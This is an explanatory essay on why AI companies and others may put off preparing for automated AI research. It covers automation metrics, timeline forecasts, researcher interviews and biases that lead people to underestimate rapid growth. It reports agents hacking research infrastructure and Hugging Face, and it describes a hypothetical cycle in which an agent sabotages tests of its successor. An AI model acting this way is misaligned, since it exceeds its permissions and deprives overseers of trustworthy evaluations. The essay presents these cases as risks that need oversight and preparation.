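# Barriers to preparing early for transformative AI, and the risk of putting the work off

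## What transformative automation is and what preparing for it involves

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by this effect, so one very capable system could qualify, and so could many narrower ones used across the economy. Much of the debate about how such a change might happen concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, are all pursuing it. They do so through internal deployment, which means using their own models for their own work, often before the public has access to them.

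Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Companies define the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that no such system exists yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. By that definition, it has already begun. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by the automation of AI R&D. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to one, because shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas could hold progress back even in a heavily automated laboratory.

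Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Nobody has a method that does this reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the company does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

### Why AI research is a special case

Automating AI research, unlike automating accounting, produces better AI, including AI that is better at research, so the gains can feed back into the process that produced them. The main consequence for safety planning is less time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay in the newsletter A Strange Attractor, points out that dangerous capabilities might come sooner along with useful ones. It leaves open whether defences and safety research would keep pace, and whether people could understand events quickly enough to respond.

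Automation also raises the problem of who checks the work. An outside auditor can find an accounting program's errors, but inside an AI company, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) increasingly write the training code, filter the data and build the tests for the next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a possible "misalignment cycle" in which an agent with unintended aims influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests that would expose the successor's faults. The company sees good results and puts the successor to work on the model after that. Each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last. This threat is hypothetical, and the 2026 incidents that the paper cites at this point involve agents trying to hack outside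 organisations, not corrupting their successors.

Commercial pressure makes the checking problem worse, for a reason that a piece of arithmetic known as Amdahl's law captures. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the research process and does that part *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 90% and *s* at 10, the factor is about 5.3. Even with infinitely fast AI it cannot exceed 10, because the tenth of the work left to humans takes as long as before. To go further, the company has to hand some of that tenth to AI, and halving it doubles the limit. As the rest of the work speeds up, human judgement and approval therefore take up a larger share of the total time, and that time seems harder to justify. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that sessions with its model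 Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

### The automation scale

The research group Epoch AI divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It rates each task from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. The descriptions of the levels below follow Anthropic and press accounts, except for the lower levels, which are filled in from Envisioning's summary of the taxonomy.

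| Level | Division of labour |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part in the task |
| AL1–AL2 | AI assists, to a smaller or larger degree |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction; people make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it, with nobody involved |

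In September 2026 Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at "collaborates" or higher (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). No measured part of the work had reached AL5.

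Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and its own models supplied the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two weaknesses that the company acknowledges: AI is grading AI, and outsiders have no standard method for comparing companies. The index also doesn't show whether the 26% of work that AI leads is the important part. An average can hide a single line of research in which AI already leads every step, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the levels task by task.

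The same paper's opening summary reads too much into the rise to 26%, taking it to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. At AL4, a person still sets the task and approves the result, and the paper later reports that people still make consequential decisions to proceed or stop.

### Code share and research speed

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote. It was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues put it above 90% by November. The figure doesn't measure how good the code is, whether anyone needed it, or how much of research consists of writing code.

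The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up Anthropic's work, judging by the company's other measurements. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI, which Anthropic suspected was also too high. In August, when Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code, the company still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

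The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after months of access to the company. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's model capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research. So although AI writes nine-tenths of Anthropic's code, the company appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, rather than ten times.

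Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. Another part may be that people use code for different things when it is easier to produce. One suggestion, from an online discussion that Thomas Kwa of METR started about the eightfold figure, is that engineers now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

A doubling is still a large effect, and it occurred while people were still choosing the research directions. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized the company for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A safety plan that starts only when some task reaches AL5 could start late.

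### Agent workdays

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent workday is eight hours of running time. For October the company reported 5.7, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) gives that figure per researcher per calendar day, so the two numbers may not be directly comparable. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so the growth since August could be steeper than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7.

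Either way, the unit is time spent running, so an agent that works all night on a hopeless approach counts the same as one that finds a bug. OpenAI's success rates give a better idea of what the hours produce. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, and that alone could move the averages.

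Judgement is harder to measure, and the evidence conflicts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

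AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test with no score for agents to optimize. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging. Still, the contrast with scored tasks fits what OpenAI's staff report. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, credited every central idea to people. For its November successor, some described working out ideas with the company's coding agent.

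### What preparation consists of

Preparing for this kind of automation involves more than alignment research. It includes at least six kinds of work, each with a recent example.

Technical research develops methods for making AI systems safe and checking that they are. One example is the problem in Anthropic's April experiment of how a weaker supervisor can supervise a stronger model, which people will face once models outperform them.

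Security involves keeping outsiders away from the models and preventing the models from leaving their assigned environments. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

Preparing involves having staff in place before they are urgently needed. The documented time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers. Much of the increase came after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

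Computing budgets limit how many safety experiments anyone can run. In one sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. The company considers these figures conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Some safety research also depends more on people than on computing power. But measuring one week's use doesn't commit Anthropic to a future share, which a budget would have to set in advance.

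A decision rule settles in advance what a company will do if a given event, called a trigger, occurs. Companies write many such rules into a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills under the company's framework. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of that reduction. The rule constrained one model and left total training almost unchanged. That may be all it was meant to do, but it suggests that such a rule may not give people much more time to prepare.

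Outside oversight lets someone without a stake in the product check the company's account. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most extensive example so far, but it had clear limits. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could disclose the removal. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the project.

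### Postponement and delegation to AI

A company can defer any of this work in two ways. Postponement means leaving preparatory work until later, regardless of who will do it, as when a firm puts off hiring security engineers until next year. Delegation to AI means leaving safety work to future AI systems, on the expectation that they will do it faster or better. A firm that expects its 2028 models to solve alignment is delegating, and usually postponing as well. If it starts work now on tests of whether those models can be trusted with alignment research, it is delegating the research without postponing the preparation.

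The case for postponing preparation is that early work may address the wrong system and that the work takes less effort as tools improve. In April 2026, Claude cleared a backlog of software faults at Anthropic with more than 800 fixes; the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Waiting did no lasting damage there, because the faults could still be fixed when a method requiring less labor became available. A breach of a training system is different, since the harm may be done before the repair starts. Whether work can wait depends on how its lead time, the time between starting it and having a usable result, compares with the timeline, a forecast of when the relevant capability will exist. The danger is that too much work is left for crunch time, the short period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research and most critical safety decisions must be made.

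Forecasts of when AI could take over safety research do not establish whether people could trust the results. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028, can also be an automated safety researcher. If that is right, the acceleration that creates the problem also supplies labour for solving it. But the systems doing the work might share the faults they are looking for, and people already review only a tiny fraction of what agents do. More time does not remove that risk, and a very capable model could increase it if its errors were harder to spot.

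A company can postpone any of the six kinds of preparation, but some are easier to delegate than others. It can plausibly delegate much of the technical research and some of the security engineering. It is hard to see how a company could delegate the rule for when to stop its own agents, or the outside check on whether it followed that rule, without defeating their purpose.

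## How soon people in the field expect it, and the case that it is further off

Many of the people at AI companies who have given a view expect automated AI research within a few years, and some expect it in 2027, so their delay in preparing for it needs explaining. There is also a serious case that AI's effects will come more slowly, though it applies better to society at large than to AI companies themselves.

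### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give a detailed account of what researchers say in private. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology firms.

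Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. These answers don't give a timeline, and the participants disagreed about when the automation would come.

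In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 21 of the 25 interviewees clearly addressed how AI might come to match human AI researchers, and 12 of those 21 expected current trends to continue until it did. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and several thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. At least 11 must therefore have called the risk urgent while doubting that explosive growth would follow.

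Much of the doubt was about whether AI could come up with good research ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from deciding what is worth researching, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student pointed out that nobody can tell beforehand which idea will change a discipline. Field adds that without an answer key, there is little to train an AI on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a similar doubt about short timelines. In *Import AI 467*, he took the rejection of two agent-written research papers in 2026 as a sign that full automation could take longer.

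Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. In universities, raising the subject carried a professional risk. One PhD student said it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewees offered three explanations for the difference: believers leave academia for the companies, company staff have watched earlier sceptical arguments fail, and companies have investors to impress. Only the second would be a reason for outsiders to give the company researchers' view extra weight, and the interviews don't show which explanation is right.

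The sample also leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten through introductions and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The other 157 people invited did not take part, and people who find the idea silly have less reason to give an hour to the study. The researchers tried to correct for this by inviting published critics and asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. Field devised the categories alone, and Claude helped to sort participants into them for the charts.

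"Twenty of 25" is therefore a poor estimate of opinion among AI researchers generally. The company researchers' accounts of conversations at work may be more useful, because they describe colleagues who were not in the sample.

### Milestones since the interviews

The interviewees also named achievements that would change their minds, and AI has since reached several of them. A researcher at a frontier company was watching for AI that could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and guessed this was about five doublings away. At the four-month doubling time the researcher assumed, AI would have reached that level in spring 2027.

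AI reached that point sooner for some kinds of programming. Clark reports results from MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours that the benchmark's makers think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. A professor had asked for 10,000 lines of correct code, and models have now rebuilt programs whose originals contain 16,000 and 61,000 lines. MirrorCode suits AI well because a model can keep checking its output against the original program's. Even so, 8 of the 25 programs were not fully reproduced by any model.

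Field lists top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones passed since the interviews. That hardly counts as a successful prediction, since one interviewee had already described the result as recent. A better example is another milestone proposed in the interviews, an AI that trains a seven-billion-parameter model with very little human help. Field points to a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again, though the models it trains may be smaller.

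AI does not yet seem to have reached the milestones that concern ideas and overall speed. A PhD student wanted to see AI invent a new approach to post-training, which shapes a model after its initial training, and verify it on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The student expected something like this within one or two years, but OpenAI's staff still credited people with the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra's initial training. Another interviewee's milestone was a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, well above the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in March. So far AI has done best on engineering, which even the sceptics tended to think was the easier part.

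### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier companies published an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They add that nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also write that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

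The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August, and Clark gave it as about 1,337. The signers include many senior researchers but also recruiters and sales staff, so the total does not measure opinion among AI researchers.

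Signing the open letter does not commit anyone to a date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the wording lets people sign even if they think it is too early to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Signers' comments vary a good deal. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI in 3 to 10 years, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI writes that many experts find an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not consider the present pace dangerous, but thinks faster AI research could make it so over the next couple of years. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be planned.

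OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most signers, both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signers at these companies were therefore not defying their employers and risked less by signing. This makes an individual signature weaker evidence of a strongly held private belief, but it makes the statement better evidence of what the companies are prepared to say officially.

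OpenAI's response was less urgent than many of the comments. The company said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

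### Dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes detailed timelines and revises them often. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

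In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly.

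On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

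The biggest reason the forecasters changed their minds was METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters converted into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
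|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each gain in general capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model that assumes software advances alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
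| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, since several start from figures about Anthropic and most assume that a recent trend will continue. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2, and much of the case for the revision would disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that they may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

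Since April 2025, the group has moved its forecast dates several years later and then most of the way back. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a safety plan that works only if one of these dates is right would be fragile.

The companies' dates are similar. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). His prediction now looks somewhat early, since in October OpenAI's agents still could not finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Executives' predictions also help companies raise money and attract staff, so they are better evidence of what a company is planning for than of when a capability will arrive.

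### The case for a slower course

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

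In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of events lies between a more capable model and a changed society. A model has little effect until people use it, which usually requires organisations to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people have many opportunities along the way to encourage the benefits and limit the harms, so the speed of capability development matters less than it seems. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many limits on an AI system's power, such as what people permit it to do, lie outside the system, and it can't remove those by improving its own design.

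A past forecast gives their view some support. In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, as he has conceded.

The historian Henry Adams's forecasts are an early example of the risk in extending a curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of accelerating progress in 1904. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about transformative AI depend heavily on beliefs about history and technological change, such as whether steep growth tends to last and how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. If they are right, expertise in language models gives no special authority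 on when society will change.

The case for a slower course is compatible with rapid AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their central claim is that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. They think many AI executives overlook this when they predict a century of progress within a few years.

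This argument is strong for transformative AI, since a hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself every time a better model comes out. It is weaker for AI R&D automation, because a company using a model for its own research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. The company already employs the experts, and much of the work takes place on computers it controls. Computing power may still limit this automation, as people in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues suggested, and so may the time people take to check results. But most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe come later, when the technology spreads beyond the company.

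Internal deployment also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The OpenAI model that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal one. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and four expected a public release. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that internal use is a kind of deployment, and that people outside the company should set limits on it too. But somebody would have to design those limits before the companies' research speeds up much further.

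Someone could therefore accept both views, expecting companies to automate most of their research by 2028 and the wider economy to take decades to adjust. There would still be work to do now. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of institutions and say that resilience, society's capacity to adapt to harms it did not foresee, is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Staff who have not given a view

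Most employees of AI companies have neither signed the statement nor given an interview, and hardly anything is known about their timelines. Someone who didn't sign may think automation is distant, but they may instead distrust the government, worry about their career, or never have seen the statement. Google and Meta employees together supplied only 253 of the first signatures, a tiny share of their combined workforce, though most of that workforce does not build frontier models. Nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, so some may have thought even this mild request was risky to sign.

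Even less is known about companies outside the West. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focus on applications, and that people there who hear about an intelligence explosion tend to think it is impossible or years away.

When a company postpones preparation, however, the beliefs that matter most are those of the people who set its priorities. The chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Since July 2026, at least, it has been hard to argue that those companies delay because their leaders think automation is far away. The harder question is why people who think it may come soon still leave so much of the preparation for later.

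## Why fast change is underestimated

The leaders of the largest AI companies have said publicly that automated AI research could be close. Most of the other people needed for preparation, including government officials, academics and much of the companies' own staff, have not said this, and some of them may overestimate how much time is left. Psychologists have documented several ways in which people mistake a near event for a distant one. Hardly any of their subjects were AI developers, so the findings may not apply to that group.

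### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when each period's increase is proportional to its current size, so it doubles at regular intervals. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become, often by assuming its growth is closer to linear.

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, growing 64-fold. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues assumed this rate for the length of tasks AI can do. Someone who instead expects the gain of the last four months, which is half of today's amount, to repeat every four months would predict only 4-fold growth in two years, and would not expect 64-fold growth for 42 years. For deciding when to start preparing, the error in the date matters more than the error in the amount.

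Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare several formulas that researchers have used to describe the error. Suppose the true value after *t* periods is κ(1 + ρ)^*t*, where κ is the starting value and ρ the growth rate. In the oldest model, people answer as if the value were ακ(1 + ρ)^(β*t*), with β between 0 and 1, as though less time were passing. In early experiments β was typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If β were 0.2, people would treat six doublings as little more than one. A later model treats each person's estimate as a weighted average of exponential and straight-line growth, which allows some people to be accurate and others to ignore compounding.

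The oldest model of this underestimation is an experiment in William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people an air pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for the 1979 figure. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so five more steps lead to about 22,000, while adding the last year's rise five times gives only 613. Teichman and Zamir report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022) that in some versions, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Seeing the series as a curve did not improve their estimates.

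Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls this study "seriously flawed". The numbers do not quite follow an exponential function, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. A careful participant could have noticed that the ratio between successive years was falling, from 2.86 to 2.75 to 2.69, and expected the rise to slow. Some of the 90% may therefore have expected slower growth than the experimenters did, rather than miscalculated. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but point out that a large body of later research supports the general finding.

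Savings at a fixed rate of interest leave no such room for disagreement. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked 99 students how much they would have after depositing $400 a month at 10% a year. For 40 years of saving, the median answer was less than a tenth of the correct amount, or about $2.2 million too low. Students who were given a calculator and told to use it did no better than those who guessed, because about 60% of them added up the deposits and then added 10% to the total once. All of them believed the calculations had made their answers more accurate.

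In a second experiment, McKenzie and Liersch found that this misunderstanding also led people to underestimate the cost of waiting to save. This is the closest this research comes to the question of postponing safety work, but the parallel is loose because a savings account pays a known rate on early deposits, while nobody knows how much starting alignment research early would help.

There is some evidence that the bias affects decisions outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used a 1983 survey of roughly 4,000 American households. Interviewers asked how much it would cost in total to repay $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate those payments implied. Someone who answered $1,200 might say 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month and so owes the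 full $1,000 only at the start. According to an early version of the work, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, about 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low, typically by around 30 percentage points. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists allowed for many other differences between households.

It is less clear whether the furniture question measures exponential growth bias. McKenzie and Liersch object that a person can get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks, which is a different mistake. The link with borrowing is also only a correlation. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007), another paper from the same project, found that more biased households paid about 3 to 4 percentage points more on loans from lightly regulated lenders, but not significantly more elsewhere. This suggests that the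 error is costly only in some settings, and that borrowers may not need good intuitions about interest if lenders have to show them the correct rate.

### Forecasts of Covid-19 cases

During the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could study how people perceived fast growth that everybody was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their figures for the first three days were too high, so they misjudged how steeply cases were rising rather than thinking the epidemic was small. The study is an imperfect test of forecasting because participants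 were recalling or guessing past figures.

The third study is more useful. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated how many cases there would be in 15 days. One group gave only the final figure. The other first estimated four intermediate figures, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher. That group also expressed more support for social distancing, but Lammers and colleagues did not measure whether participants went on to practise it.

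Schonger and Sele tested whether people's estimates of growth depend on how the growth rate is stated. In late March 2020 they asked 227 participants, nearly all students at Swiss universities, how many infections a hypothetical country with 974 would have in 30 days. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

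| | Told the daily growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days): correct answer | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Median estimate | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Share who guessed too low | 90% | 67% |
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days): correct answer | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |
| Median estimate | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Share who guessed too low | 65% | 41% |

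The 256,000 is what 1,000 becomes after eight doublings, but the question called for ten. The median student in that group probably did not assume linear growth and just stopped doubling too early. When growth was slower and stated as a doubling time, the median answer was slightly too high. So the bias is not universal and its size varies. It is worst when growth is fast and stated as a percentage.

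Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. More than 80% of the students in each group thought that most other participants had guessed too low, yet in the fast case most of them had guessed too low themselves. Training helps somewhat. According to Teichman and Zamir, advanced students of economics and business still show the bias, but less than other students. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots and found that those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less.

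These results give some reason to doubt that exponential growth bias is strong inside frontier AI companies. Their researchers are numerate, and people who measure AI progress often state it as a doubling time, the form that misled the Swiss students least. The bias is more plausible among people who follow AI through news of successive models, because they have to work out the rate of progress for themselves.

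### Normalcy bias

People can also misjudge a danger when no arithmetic is involved. Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of an approaching disaster as part of ordinary life, and so to underestimate how likely or disruptive it will be. The idea comes from research on disaster warnings. In June 1965 a flood forced about 3,700 families in Denver to leave their homes, and the sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed 278 of them for *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969). Most had at first disbelieved the warnings, whoever gave them. Many then looked for confirmation from relatives, neighbours or the radio.

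*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by Bibb Latané and John Darley, shows one way this can happen. In the experiment, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. 75% of those who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Afterwards, the students who hadn't reported the smoke mostly said they had decided it was steam or air-conditioning vapour rather than a fire. They had taken the other people's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless.

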